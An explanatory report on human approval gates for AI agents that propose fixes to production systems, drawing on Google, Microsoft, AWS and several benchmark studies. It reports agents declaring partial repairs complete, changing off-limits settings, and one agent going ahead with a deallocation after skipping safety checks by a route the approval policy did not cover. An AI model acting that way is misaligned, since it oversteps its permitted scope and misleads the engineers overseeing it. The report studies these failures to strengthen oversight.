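# Human approval of production fixes proposed by AI agents: how well review catches confident wrong answers

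## What an approval gate for AI-proposed fixes is

An approval gate blocks a proposed action until an authorised person approves it. Operations teams used approval procedures for risky changes long before language models existed, but some proposals now come from AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and runs software tools over several steps. Companies including Google and Microsoft let these agents investigate failures in running services and recommend repairs. The companies still require a person to approve the riskier repairs, and that person must decide, often within minutes, whether the agent has diagnosed the failure correctly.

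### From alert to recovery

Production is the live system that real users depend on. When something in production breaks, monitoring software sends an alert, or "page", to the on-call engineer, the person whose shift it is to respond. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) follows one such engineer, Ramón, through a simulated outage. "SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping services running. Ramón's group looks after infrastructure that many Google products run on, and its engineers typically have five minutes to acknowledge a page.

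The next step after the page is remediation, or mitigation, which means acting to end or reduce the failure, for example by restarting a program, rolling back to an earlier version, moving traffic elsewhere or adding capacity. Root cause analysis, which finds the fault that produced the symptoms, usually waits until users are no longer being harmed. The incident closes with a written review called a postmortem. Google's engineers track how quickly they stop the harm, not how quickly they finish the repair, so a reviewer will often have to judge a proposed fix before anyone has established the cause.

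Most of the early work is searching. A running service produces telemetry: metrics (numbers over time, such as an error rate), logs (records of individual events) and traces (the path of one request through many programs). Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE* that Google's investigating agents read all three, along with a map of which systems depend on which, before forming a hypothesis. In Ramón's incident, the agent fetched the details of the alert, looked for measurements that had changed together and searched the logs for anomalies. It then picked a restart from a closed set of standard remediations and filled in the specifics. Ramón read the plan, thought it looked solid, and typed "SGTM, execute the restart" ("sounds good to me").

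The restart failed. The agent then noticed that Ramón's job was the only one failing in its cell, a group of machines that share work. This suggested that the fault was in the service's own program or configuration, not the infrastructure. Ramón directed the agent to the source code, and in under two minutes it found a logic error in a recent configuration push. It wrote a change that reverted the configuration and added a safeguard. The service recovered after the change passed review and rolled out.

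Carlesso and Medrano Llamas tell this as a story about speed, in which the agent recovered quickly from the failed restart. That is reasonable, since a restart is a low-risk thing to try and this one lost only a little time. But it also shows the problem with gates, because a competent engineer looked at the proposal, judged it sound and approved it, yet it did not fix the fault.

### Google's five levels, and the gate at L2

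*AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, sorts operational AI on a scale from L0 to L4 by how much of the work a person still does.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves | Who carries out the change | Who directs a response of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | System | Person | Person | Person |
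| L2, partial autonomy | System | Person | System | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | System | System | System | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | System | System | System | System |

L3 covers only specific, well-defined scenarios, and people still handle novel situations. At L4, the system would also monitor the effects of its own actions, try something else if the first attempt failed, and keep working on the incident until the service was stable.

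The approval gate is at L2, where the system can carry out a change only after a person approves it. By that definition, Ramón's restart was an L2 action.

An L1 agent may name a likely cause and suggest what to do, but the engineer decides and then does it by hand. One such tool, tested by Google, gives the on-call engineer a single credible lead with steps for verifying it. In controlled comparisons, Google measured a 10% reduction in the mean time to mitigate an incident. This result doesn't show how often the lead was wrong or what engineers did when it was.

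L1 and L2 differ in only one cell of the table, but the practical difference may be larger. At L1 an engineer has to find the right machine and type the command, and may notice something odd at several points along the way. At L2 the engineer only decides whether to approve the fix. Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent, a commercial product, shows how little that decision can involve. In "review mode" the agent reports that a named production service is running slowly because of high memory usage, proposes to restart it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and displays two buttons, Approve and Deny. Only users with the administrator role can approve. In "autonomous mode" the same agent restarts the service and reports afterwards. Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send an email or post to a chat channel without approval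 unless the customer adds separate controls.

At such a gate, the agent submits a proposal that consists of a diagnosis, a specific action, its target and the supporting evidence. Microsoft's sample message has the first three, but its only evidence is the phrase about memory, with no graph or log line to support it. The reviewer, usually the on-call engineer, approves or rejects the proposal. The executor, a component separate from the agent, carries out approved actions. This separation means that the agent can draft a change but can't apply it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, treats the separation as basic to safe design.

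Google treats L2 as temporary. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it applies when a safety check has failed, or when the company is using a short period of human approval to build trust in the safeguards. A reviewer who sees only proposals that failed an automated check has reason to suspect each one, whereas a reviewer who has to review every proposal during a trial period will see a long run of correct ones if the agent is good. Google's incident-response agent, AI Operator, currently needs a person's approval for critical operations and acts alone on minor incidents.

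### Why people expect a gate to help

The simplest way a reviewer might catch a wrong fix is by having information the agent lacks. For example, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas point out that rolling a program back is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a new configuration. An engineer who knows that a colleague is halfway through such a push can stop a rollback that otherwise looks safe. But the engineer has to know about the push, remember it under pressure, and read the proposal closely enough to make the connection. An agent that has just read a service's logs, traces and dependencies may well have more information about the last ten minutes than an engineer who has just been paged. Bilal and colleagues also suggest that junior operators may benefit from an agent's guidance on procedure but be less able to detect its plausible errors.

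People also expect an approval gate to provide an independent check. Two judgements are safer than one if they don't tend to share the same mistakes, which is hard to achieve. A reviewer who reads the agent's summary and follows its links sees evidence the agent selected, and will tend to repeat its mistakes. Google's engineers address a similar problem with AI-written code by requiring strict isolation between the agent that writes the program and the agent that defines the tests or reviews the output, so that one does not pass its bias to the other. A human reviewer gets comparable independence only with access to the raw telemetry and time to use it.

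An approval gate is also meant to provide accountability. A named person who approves each change has a reason to look hard and can explain the decision later. Only the careful look can prevent an outage, and it depends on the reviewer having the authority to refuse and losing nothing by refusing. That is doubtful during an incident, when every minute of delay hurts users and counts against the team's figures. Google's postmortems are blameless by design, so fear of punishment cannot be what makes reviewers there careful. Naming an approver also doesn't settle who is responsible. Bilal and colleagues leave responsibility with the owner of the deployment, who chose how much authority to give the agent and how to build the gate.

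Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, list these assumptions: a reviewer needs time, expertise, evidence, authority and incentives. They say an organisation that supplies a reviewer without them has "fictional human oversight". The paper is a perspective piece with no new measurements, so it cannot show how common such oversight is, but its list is an excellent checklist for assessing a particular gate.

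### Confident wrong answers and second looks

The test of an approval gate is the confident wrong answer, a mistaken diagnosis or fix that the agent presents with no sign of doubt. Bilal and colleagues write that agents which are wrong but confident "create the worst operational incidents". They make this claim in passing, while arguing for better measures of confidence, and don't compare incidents to support it. It is still plausible, because the reviewer doesn't get the cue to check that an admission of doubt would give. The reviewer also can't sort good proposals from bad by their tone, since the confidence a model expresses in words need not match how often it is right.

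A confident wrong answer calls for a second look, a check in which the reviewer examines evidence that could show the proposal to be wrong before deciding. Suppose Ramón had confirmed that the restart command named the right job and that policy allowed restarts at that hour. Both checks are worth making, but both would have passed whether or not a bad configuration was to blame. If he had asked whether neighbouring jobs were failing, or what had changed recently, the answers would have cast doubt on a restart as the cure. A check that is useless for one kind of error can still be a second look for another. Confirming the job's name, for example, is the right test for a proposal aimed at the wrong target.

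Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of AI code auditors, uses the literature's existing terms for these two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. At an approval gate, a reviewer who approves a restart that the telemetry contradicts makes an error of commission. If the agent's proposal leaves out a recent configuration push and the reviewer therefore never thinks of it, that is an error of omission.

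The standard account of automation bias is Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of empirical studies of people using automated and decision-support systems. They found the bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. Training and instructions did not prevent it. They also found that simple practice does not cure complacency, a closely related problem in which people monitor a machine less well because other tasks compete for their attention. An engineer handling an outage has the same competing demands, with several dashboards open and colleagues asking for news.

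All of this predates language-model agents, so applying it to them is an inference, though a reasonable one. There is little direct evidence. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no study devoted to how people work with an operational agent over a long period. Some studies asked engineers whether a diagnosis seemed correct or readable, but those ratings do not measure automation bias or fatigue.

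### Three kinds of yes

An engineer may click Approve after taking a second look at the proposal, finding nothing against it and agreeing with it. The engineer may also click without reading, because the last thirty proposals were fine or because the outage is getting worse. Or the engineer may click after working in good faith through a set of checks, none of which could have exposed the fault.

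An ordinary approval log records all three kinds of approval the same way. The log in Ramón's incident stores what the AI proposed and what the human approved, which meets compliance requirements but doesn't show which kind of approval it was. Bilal and colleagues propose a fuller record, with the approver's role, the decision and the material under review, including the checks and the rollout plan. That record would show what the reviewer had available, but not what the reviewer looked at or whether anything in the material could have counted against the proposal.

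Kasneci and Kasneci warn that when people approve most outputs unchanged, the cause may be a good model or ceremonial review, and that organisations should not confuse the two. Their warning should also cover approvals that follow useless checks, where the reviewer makes a real effort. Timing the reviews would expose many instant approvals but not these, because an engineer who spends six minutes confirming facts irrelevant to the diagnosis looks the same from the outside as one who spends six minutes testing it.

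The confusion has practical consequences because companies use approvals to decide when to remove the gate. Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode, observe the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch the patterns they "consistently approve" to autonomous mode. Under that rule, an approval given without reading the proposal counts as much as a careful one. Google says it requires more before an agent advances: statistically significant success against records of the correct fix that human experts have verified. But some of those records also depend on an approval step, in which on-call engineers accept, modify or reject an automatically generated description of the fix they applied.

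## Finding out how often the agent is wrong, and how

An approval gate is there to stop wrong proposals, so its designer first needs to know how common they are. Suppose an agent submits 200 proposals a month and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones. If 5% are wrong, five bad fixes reach production each month, and if 40% are wrong, forty do. Even the lower rate carries a risk, because a reviewer who sees nineteen good proposals in every twenty may well stop reading them closely. An agent that is wrong 40% of the time probably isn't ready to propose changes to production at all.

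The designer also needs to know what kinds of errors the agent makes, because a check that exposes one kind can miss another. If the agent tends to misread logs, graphs supporting its diagnosis may help the reviewer catch its mistakes, but they will not help if it usually finds the fault and picks the wrong repair.

### Replaying incidents with known answers

The most direct way to measure how often the agent is wrong is to test it on incidents the company has already solved. The agent gets only the information that existed at the time, and someone compares its answer with the fix that worked. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* with 12 software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. They gave their agents the code as it stood just before each repair, hid everything written later, and tuned the prompts on a separate set of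 incidents. The agents produced three ranked explanations for each failure.

People disagreed about the scores even when they had the real fix to compare against. Two engineers from the driving-software team rated the explanations on a five-point scale with a written definition for each point. One accepted at least one explanation in nine of the 12 incidents and the other in only four, so the failure rate was 25% or 67% depending on the engineer. An automatic score was higher. In ten incidents, at least one explanation named a file that the real fix had changed. But in three incidents the agents found the right file or module and misunderstood how the fault worked, and neither engineer accepted those explanations. Anyone running such a replay should write down what counts as correct before seeing the agent's answers, and have more than one person score a sample.

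Replay also can't test an agent's fix, because the outage ended months ago. Researchers get around this by injecting known faults into a test copy of a system. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 such problems and scores each attempt on both diagnosis and repair. A language model grades the diagnosis against a nine-question checklist, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. Across agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, success ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% for diagnosis and from 40.4% to 78.5% for repair.

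A single combined score would hide cases where the agent diagnoses the fault correctly but proposes the wrong fix. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 302 injected faults in a demonstration online shop. The strongest language models, given retrieved reference material, named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid recovery action in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a method identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, it chose an invalid action 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. A reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would have approved all of those invalid actions.

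"Valid" here means the action fits a list of acceptable operations and targets for that incident. Qi and colleagues ran one model's valid proposals on the live system, and 146 of the model's 302 answers were both valid and successful. They didn't run the invalid proposals, so some of those might have worked too.

### Google's evaluation data

Google combines replay with a ranking of how much it trusts each answer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of data. Human experts verify the gold data. Programs generate the silver data, and Google calibrates their confidence against the gold data and sets a minimum quality. Automatic labelling rules produce the bronze data. Because experts can't check everything, Google sends them a varied sample from different kinds of incident.

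Precision is the share of the agent's proposed mitigations that are correct, and the remaining share is its error rate. If the bronze labels contain mistakes, the precision Google observes will differ from the true precision. Google can use the gold sample to estimate the difference.

Every night, Google runs its agents against a changing set of recent real incidents. A language model grades the agent's investigation, and a fixed comparison scores the proposed mitigation, which earns credit only if it matches the exact parameters in the gold data. "Rollback" earns no credit unless the answer also names the right program and version. This is a sensible standard for a gate, because the executor will run whatever parameters the proposal contains.

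Exact matching can make an agent look worse than it is, because it marks down a different fix that would also have worked. The gold labels could also make an agent look better than it is. On-call engineers help create them, and if an engineer accepts a wrong automatic description of the fix, an agent that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. The white paper explains this method but does not report how often AI Operator's proposals pass.

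### ARGUS: sound diagnoses and weaker fixes

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) reports a smaller test but describes individual errors in much more detail. The diagnostic agent it tests, also called ARGUS, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and investigates failures in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across a group of machines. When an alert appears in the company's Slack chat, ARGUS queries metrics, logs, a messaging system and the state of the machines. It then posts a brief with the root cause, the evidence, a numbered list of fixes and a confidence label. It has read-only access, so an engineer must carry out any fix.

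Before injecting ten faults into a test system at an unnamed company, the researchers wrote down which sources an experienced engineer would consult for each. ARGUS named the root cause of all ten, including three that set off the same alert for different reasons. Of its 82 tool calls, 75 succeeded, and the other seven failed because it lacked permissions or credentials.

Two raters then scored each brief on correctness (whether the diagnosis named the specific fault), evidence (whether the retrieved evidence supported every factual claim) and actionability (whether an engineer could carry out the fixes as written). A practising on-call engineer from the company reviewed the results and settled disagreements. In the final scores, the briefs fully met the correctness criterion in eight incidents, evidence in seven and actionability in seven. The only outright failures were on actionability,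 in two incidents.

In one of these, ARGUS recommended general connection checks without giving usable commands, and told the engineer to inspect Vault, a system for storing passwords and keys, although nothing in the evidence pointed to Vault. In the other, a program could not start because its configuration named an image, or packaged copy of the program, that did not exist. ARGUS diagnosed this correctly, but proposed a command that looked for the image in Amazon's registry, when the image came from Docker Hub's. The command only lists images, so it would have wasted time without damaging anything, but the same mistake in a command that deletes or restarts something could be serious.

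Both raters had given the registry command full marks. The practising engineer lowered four scores that both raters had passed, according to the study's text, although its results table marks five. They included the scores for a crashing program, where ARGUS had missed a reference to a configuration file and left out a check that its own commands needed. The raters had a written rubric and no outage to deal with, and they agreed on 25 of the 30 scores, but their agreement was weak evidence that a command would work.

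Senja and colleagues also interviewed six engineers at the company, who ranged from a recent arrival to a veteran of about 18 years. All six used the diagnosis to form their first idea of the problem but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". None wanted the agent to have full autonomy. They would start with a list of permitted commands and require approval before execution, and give the agent more power only after a long run of correct answers.

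The engineers' distrust of the fixes fits the scores, but their trust in the diagnoses is harder to interpret. ARGUS had named the right cause in every test incident, so the briefs they read contained no plainly wrong diagnosis to catch. The study therefore does not show how they would have responded to a wrong cause presented in the same format. The researchers also ran each incident only once, and the engineers were judging a tool developed inside their own organisation.

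### A confidence label that measures something else

An early version of ARGUS let the model state its own confidence. The stated confidence varied between runs of the same incident, so the researchers replaced it with a fixed rule. The rule uses the share of tool calls that succeeded and how many of three other source types contributed: written troubleshooting procedures, similar past incidents and background files.

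| Tool calls that succeeded | No other source | One other source | Two or three other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% to under 100% | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very High |

This rule does not depend on whether the diagnosis or the fix is right. The brief with the wrong registry gets the label Very High because both of its tool calls succeeded and all three other sources contributed. The other two briefs whose fixes fell short also get Very High. The three briefs with failed tool calls get only High, although the reviewing engineer judged their fixes fully actionable. Ten incidents are too few to show that higher labels generally go with worse fixes, but a reviewer who relied on the label here would have trusted the three fixes that fell short more than these three fully actionable ones.

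Two of the engineers found the label useful as a sign of gaps in the evidence. Three either ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One engineer with experience of high-stakes incidents worried that showing a confident label early would narrow the options people considered and "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several suggested letting missing evidence lower the label, but letting nothing raise it above what the evidence supports. That would make the label more cautious, though it would still describe the investigation rather than the chance that the answer is correct.

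### Two larger tests of diagnosis

ARGUS's perfect record on causes is unusual. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses using 300 recorded faults from two systems. To test reasoning alone, they extracted the alerts beforehand and supplied a map of the dependencies between each system's parts. In some runs the model received everything at once. In others it investigated step by step with simple tools, or wrote a plan and then followed it.

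They tested six open models that a company could run on its own machines: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. On the easier system, the best model's first answer had both the right location and the right type of fault in 31% of cases, compared with 2% for random guessing. On the harder one, no model got above 3.5%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Letting a model investigate in steps rarely improved its accuracy, and often made the smaller models less accurate.

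Riddell and colleagues then had GPT-5 label 3,073 transcripts for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Four were the clearest warnings of a wrong answer:

- settling too early on one explanation
- repeating steps without making progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a claim after later evidence contradicted it

When one of these signs appeared, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower. The signs are useful for an approval gate because they are visible in the agent's record before anyone knows the true cause. However, the study did not test whether a busy engineer can spot them, and a short summary for the reviewer would probably leave most of them out.

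Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave models even less information in *CloudIR-Bench*. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian and removed sentences that revealed the answer. They then asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and several open ones, to predict the cause and the mitigation from the title and a summary, without logs or metrics.

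The researchers checked 375 predicted causes and 375 predicted mitigations by hand for three of the models, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a DeepSeek-R1 variant. They judged 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the mitigations correct, but most of the correct ones lacked important details. Only seven of the causes precisely matched the real one. The models rarely declined to answer. Just 16 of the 276 incorrect answers about causes, and six of the 278 about mitigations, were refusals to guess for lack of evidence. The models usually offered a plausible story instead, even though they had so little information that declining would often have been right.

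Automatic scoring made the model's answers look more accurate than they were. Tran and colleagues used several standard measures that compare a model's text with the reference answer by counting shared words or estimating similarity of meaning. On the meaning-based measure, GPT-4.1's predicted causes averaged about 80 to 82 out of 100 on each company's reports, but only 34 of its 125 predictions were correct when checked by hand.

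In a 2022 outage, for example, Google customers could not attach files to support cases. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic between servers. The model gave a "backend service, API, or database" as the cause and still scored well. Such reports tend to state a symptom and then its cause, and the model had repeated the symptom from the summary and added a generic cause. A designer who measures an agent this way will give high marks to answers that are likely to fool a reviewer.

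### What newer models get wrong

Neither of those studies tested current models, so their low scores shouldn't be taken as today's error rates. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer combinations of model and agent software on 20 live repair tasks. A repair passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent stayed within its permitted scope. The best configuration, using GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. More reasoning made little difference. Among the eight models with five settings, the average pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest.

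These agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, but many then did too little or too much. In tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the required repair in 595 runs, and in 549 of those they declared the job complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. In 448 failed runs, the agent changed an off-limits setting, and in at least 261 of them the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. Fu and colleagues designed the tasks to expose weaknesses in leading models, so agents may well make fewer errors on a company's everyday incidents.

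Incidents that overlap are harder still. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), about sixty faults arrived during an hour, with around six active at once. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents could often locate a fault but almost never repaired it before it ended, four to twelve minutes after it began. Waiting for approval would have used up some of that time.

The figures in these studies vary with the model, the information it had and the strictness of the scoring, so a company can't use any of them as its own error rate. It has to test its own agent on its own incidents, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the tools.

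### Sorting errors by what would reveal them

The most useful way for the designer to sort a set of wrong proposals is by the check that would have exposed each one.

| Error | Example | What would reveal it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | A restart for a fault in the configuration | Evidence that fits another cause better, such as a recent change or healthy neighbouring programs | Confirming that the restart names the right program |
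| Right cause, wrong fix | A restart of a service that can't look up network addresses | Asking how the action would remove the cause | More evidence for the diagnosis |
| Right fix, wrong target | A rollback of the wrong program or version | Comparing the exact target with an independent record of what is running | Reading the explanation |
| Evidence out of reach | A missing image that another system had deleted | Looking in the system that the agent could not query | Rereading the evidence that the agent collected |

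A proposal can contain more than one of these errors, so it makes sense to record the first one that a reviewer could have caught. The partial repairs in Fu and colleagues' tests belong with the wrong fixes. The reviewer would have to ask what else is broken to catch one before approval, and a repair has to run before anyone can confirm that it lasts.

A proposal may look the same whether the agent reasoned badly or lacked evidence, but the two failures need different remedies. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes an audit that helps tell them apart. After an agent fails, a second agent receives the correct cause and tries to build a chain of evidence to it from the extracted data. If it succeeds, the first agent had the evidence but reasoned badly, so a reviewer looking at the same data might have caught the mistake. If it finds no chain, the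 reviewer would have needed evidence beyond that data.

An engineer whom Senja and colleagues interviewed described a real case of this. ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because its image was unavailable. An automatic clean-up rule in Amazon's registry had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no connection to Amazon's systems. The brief did not indicate that any information was missing. The confidence label could not reveal the gap either, because its rule counts failed tool calls, and ARGUS cannot call a system without a tool for it. A designer can list the unconnected systems in advance and show the list beside every proposal, so that the reviewer knows which systems the agent has not checked.

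## Choosing which actions wait for approval and tying each approval to one action

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls during a single incident, and no on-call engineer could review them all. A gate therefore needs a rule for which calls wait for a person. The rule also affects how well people review, because each harmless request gets the reviewer more used to approving without finding a problem. Once the reviewer approves an action, the gate must ensure that the executor runs only that action.

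### A rule based on the type of command

In review mode, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent immediately runs commands that only read information, waits for approval before running commands that change something, and blocks all deletions. A user who asks for a deletion gets an error message pointing to the Azure portal, the website where customers manage their systems by hand. The agent also blocks every command for Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys, and it can't modify a resource that an administrator has locked as read-only. In autonomous mode, the agent makes changes without waiting for approval, but the other restrictions still apply.

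A program can apply this rule by looking only at the command, without judging the diagnosis, so a persuasive but wrong explanation doesn't affect the outcome.

A command's type is a poor guide to the damage it can do. Microsoft's examples of write commands include restarting a web application and creating a role assignment, which gives a person or program access to resources. The restart takes about a minute, but the new access lasts until somebody removes it. Deallocating a virtual machine, which shuts it down and releases its hardware, also counts as a write rather than a delete, though anyone relying on the machine loses the use of it either way.

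### Operation, target and evidence

After running the agent in production for a year, Microsoft wants to replace this rule. Its engineers say the rule is safe but complain that it "treats every change alike". They argue that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time.

They propose judging the risk of each action from three inputs: the operation, its target, and the evidence for it. A restart is usually milder than a deallocation, and the failure of a critical production service hurts people in a way that the failure of a disposable test machine doesn't. The evidence has to be current and supported by more than one source.

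Microsoft added the evidence input after its agent made a mistake. The agent's instructions required five safety checks before it deallocated a virtual machine, but in one case the logging service went down when it had completed only three. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in its memory, where deallocation had been safe, and went ahead by a route that the approval policy did not cover. A permissions check would have found nothing wrong, because the agent was authorized to deallocate machines.

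Under the new design, a guard outside the agent's reasoning scores each action. Low-risk actions with current evidence run without approval, and actions with critical targets or weak evidence wait for a person to approve them. Microsoft is still building the guard and calls it the least settled part of the design. Microsoft gives no scoring thresholds, so the last column below is an interpretation of its examples.

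| Action | Rule by type of command | Operation, target and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs of a failing service | Runs | Runs |
| Restart a test machine that several current checks show to be unresponsive | Waits | Runs |
| Restart a database that the whole company depends on, with equally good evidence | Waits | Waits, because of the target |
| Deallocate a virtual machine when two of five safety checks are missing | Waits | Waits, because of the evidence |
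| Delete an apparently unused disk | Refused | Waits or refused, because nobody can undo it |

The clearest difference is that the action on the test machine no longer needs approval. The actions on the database and the virtual machine need approval under both rules, but under the risk test the reviewer also sees why, such as two missing safety checks, and so knows what to look for.

The larger effect is on the mix of requests. Suppose an agent proposes 100 writes a month and five are wrong. Under the simple rule, the reviewer sees all 100. If the risk test lets 80 run without review, including one of the wrong ones, the reviewer sees 20 requests, of which four are wrong. The share of wrong requests rises from one in twenty to one in five, so the reviewer has more reason to check each one carefully, as well as more time to do it. But one wrong action runs without review. This tradeoff is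 worthwhile if unreviewed mistakes do little harm, but not if the test sometimes classifies a critical system as disposable.

A confident wrong answer can still pass the risk test. A guard might well have allowed Ramón's restart, because the operation was low-risk and the alert behind it was real and current. But fresh, accurate evidence can also fit the wrong cause. For a high-stakes action, somebody still has to check whether another cause fits the same evidence better.

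### Google's changing level of approval

Google combines a risk judgement with what it calls progressive authorisation. An agent starts at L2, where its actions need human approval. It can earn L3 for particular situations, but can lose it for a single action if conditions look dangerous.

In the system Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, the investigating agent, AI Operator, can't run a script on production. It has to send its request to the Actuation Agent, a control program that offers it a limited set of mitigation tools. The Actuation Agent fills in the parameters and turns the request into a definite plan. It then does a dry run, which simulates the action without changing anything, confirms that the target has an open incident, and checks for other actions in progress.

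If the risk score is high or production is behaving abnormally, the Actuation Agent downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. The risk assessment accounts for current deployments, other incidents, the time of day and the service's error budget, the amount of failure its team has agreed to tolerate over a period. For example, moving traffic away from a cell is normally low-risk but may be dangerous at the busiest time of day, when the other cells have little spare capacity.

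The check for an open incident stops an agent from "repairing" a healthy service, and the check for other actions could stop a rollback while a colleague is pushing a new configuration. Neither check tests the agent's diagnosis, so during a real outage the incident check will pass right and wrong fixes alike.

A downgraded request gives the reviewer a better starting point than a routine one if it includes the reason for the downgrade. A reason such as "Another engineer is changing this service" is specific enough to investigate. If the reviewer sees only the usual Approve button, the action still waits for approval, but the reviewer doesn't know why it was downgraded.

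### How much investigation achieves on its own

A company can benefit from an agent without letting it change production. The Google tool that offers a single lead cut the mean time to mitigate by 10%, and another Google tool, Investigation Dashboards, cut it by about 44% for the incidents it supports. The dashboards gather the relevant measurements, similar past incidents and written procedures on one page, and run more than a hundred specialised checks that Google's product teams built.

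The two figures come from different tools and possibly very different incidents, so they don't show that dashboards are four times as useful as hypotheses. Google doesn't explain how it measured the 44%. The dashboards also let engineers start some repairs from a written procedure, so part of the saving may come from quicker action rather than quicker diagnosis. In both cases, a person still decided what to do.

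*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, where Somarouthu's team runs the servers that carry users' requests to the language models. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm reported that responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a finished brief 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with a recommended next action and a link from each claim to the query behind it. The on-call engineer read it and replied with one sentence.

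Reads make up 96.9% of this agent's tool calls, and Somarouthu points out that the team can require approval for the rest. In an investigation with 200 calls, about six would need approval, and some of those might only add a comment to a ticket. The percentage doesn't measure how dangerous the remaining 3.1% are. The stronger protection is that the agent has read-only credentials for the team's accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, so even a badly mistaken agent can't use them to restart a server.

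The Sunday brief left two explanations open, a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity, so the engineer had to choose between fixing the bug and escalating the problem. It is harder to make that choice without reading the brief than to click Approve, although an engineer in a hurry could still take whichever option the agent recommended.

An incident from the week before shows how a simple lookup can improve a later decision. An alarm on a new model looked like a capacity shortage across the whole model. The agent matched every error to the record of where that request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two serving cells and that the other cells had none. Approving extra capacity for the whole model based on the first impression would probably have been the wrong fix.

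### Approving a plan or approving each step

Some repairs take several actions, which makes it hard to decide what people should approve. Microsoft points out that approving every step leaves the agent no autonomy, while approving only the plan lets everything after it run unchecked. The agent may also change its plan between steps, or use a different tool to produce the same effect.

A fix may require moving traffic away from a cell, restarting the programs there and bringing the traffic back. A reviewer who sees one step at a time may find each sensible and never notice that the agent left out the step that brings the traffic back. But if the reviewer approves only the whole plan, they have to commit before learning whether the first step worked. The restart should wait if moving the traffic starts to overload the remaining cells.

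AWS has chosen a middle course for its operations agent, AWS Ops Agent (formerly AWS DevOps Agent). According to AWS's *Document history*, the agent began presenting proposed fixes during investigations in July 2026, and on August 25 AWS added "directed actions", which let the agent carry out changes. On December 2 AWS added guidance for mitigation plans that an operator runs one stage at a time and can stop or roll back.

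Staged approval seems the best default for a repair with several parts, because the reviewer can read the whole plan first and then see the result of each stage before allowing the next. The designer still has to decide where a stage ends. Restarting four identical copies of a program, one after another, doesn't need four approvals if the executor stops when one fails to come back. A new approval makes sense where new information could change the decision. If the agent revises the plan, the reviewer should have to approve the new part, however similar it looks to the old one. These approvals help only if reviewers reject bad plans and commands when they see them.

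### Building the proposal

*From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, from the log-search software company Elastic, includes a small approval gate that can serve as an example for the rest of the design. Customers of an online shop can't check out because one server process, checkout-worker-07, is using an out-of-date stored copy of prices, called a stale pricing cache. The proposed fix is to clear the cache. Elastic's workflow only simulates this step, so readers can safely try both approving and declining it.

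The workflow first searches the last 30 minutes of logs for the failure. An AI agent then examines the logs, metrics and traces, and writes an analysis into a case file. The person who wrote the workflow has already specified the repair action and the worker, so the agent only reports whether the evidence is consistent with them and can't suggest something wildly unsuitable.

The published workflow asks for approval whatever the agent concludes, even if the search finds no failures, which is a weakness when the agent's answer is confident but wrong. A real gate should stop when the search finds nothing, or at least warn the reviewer prominently.

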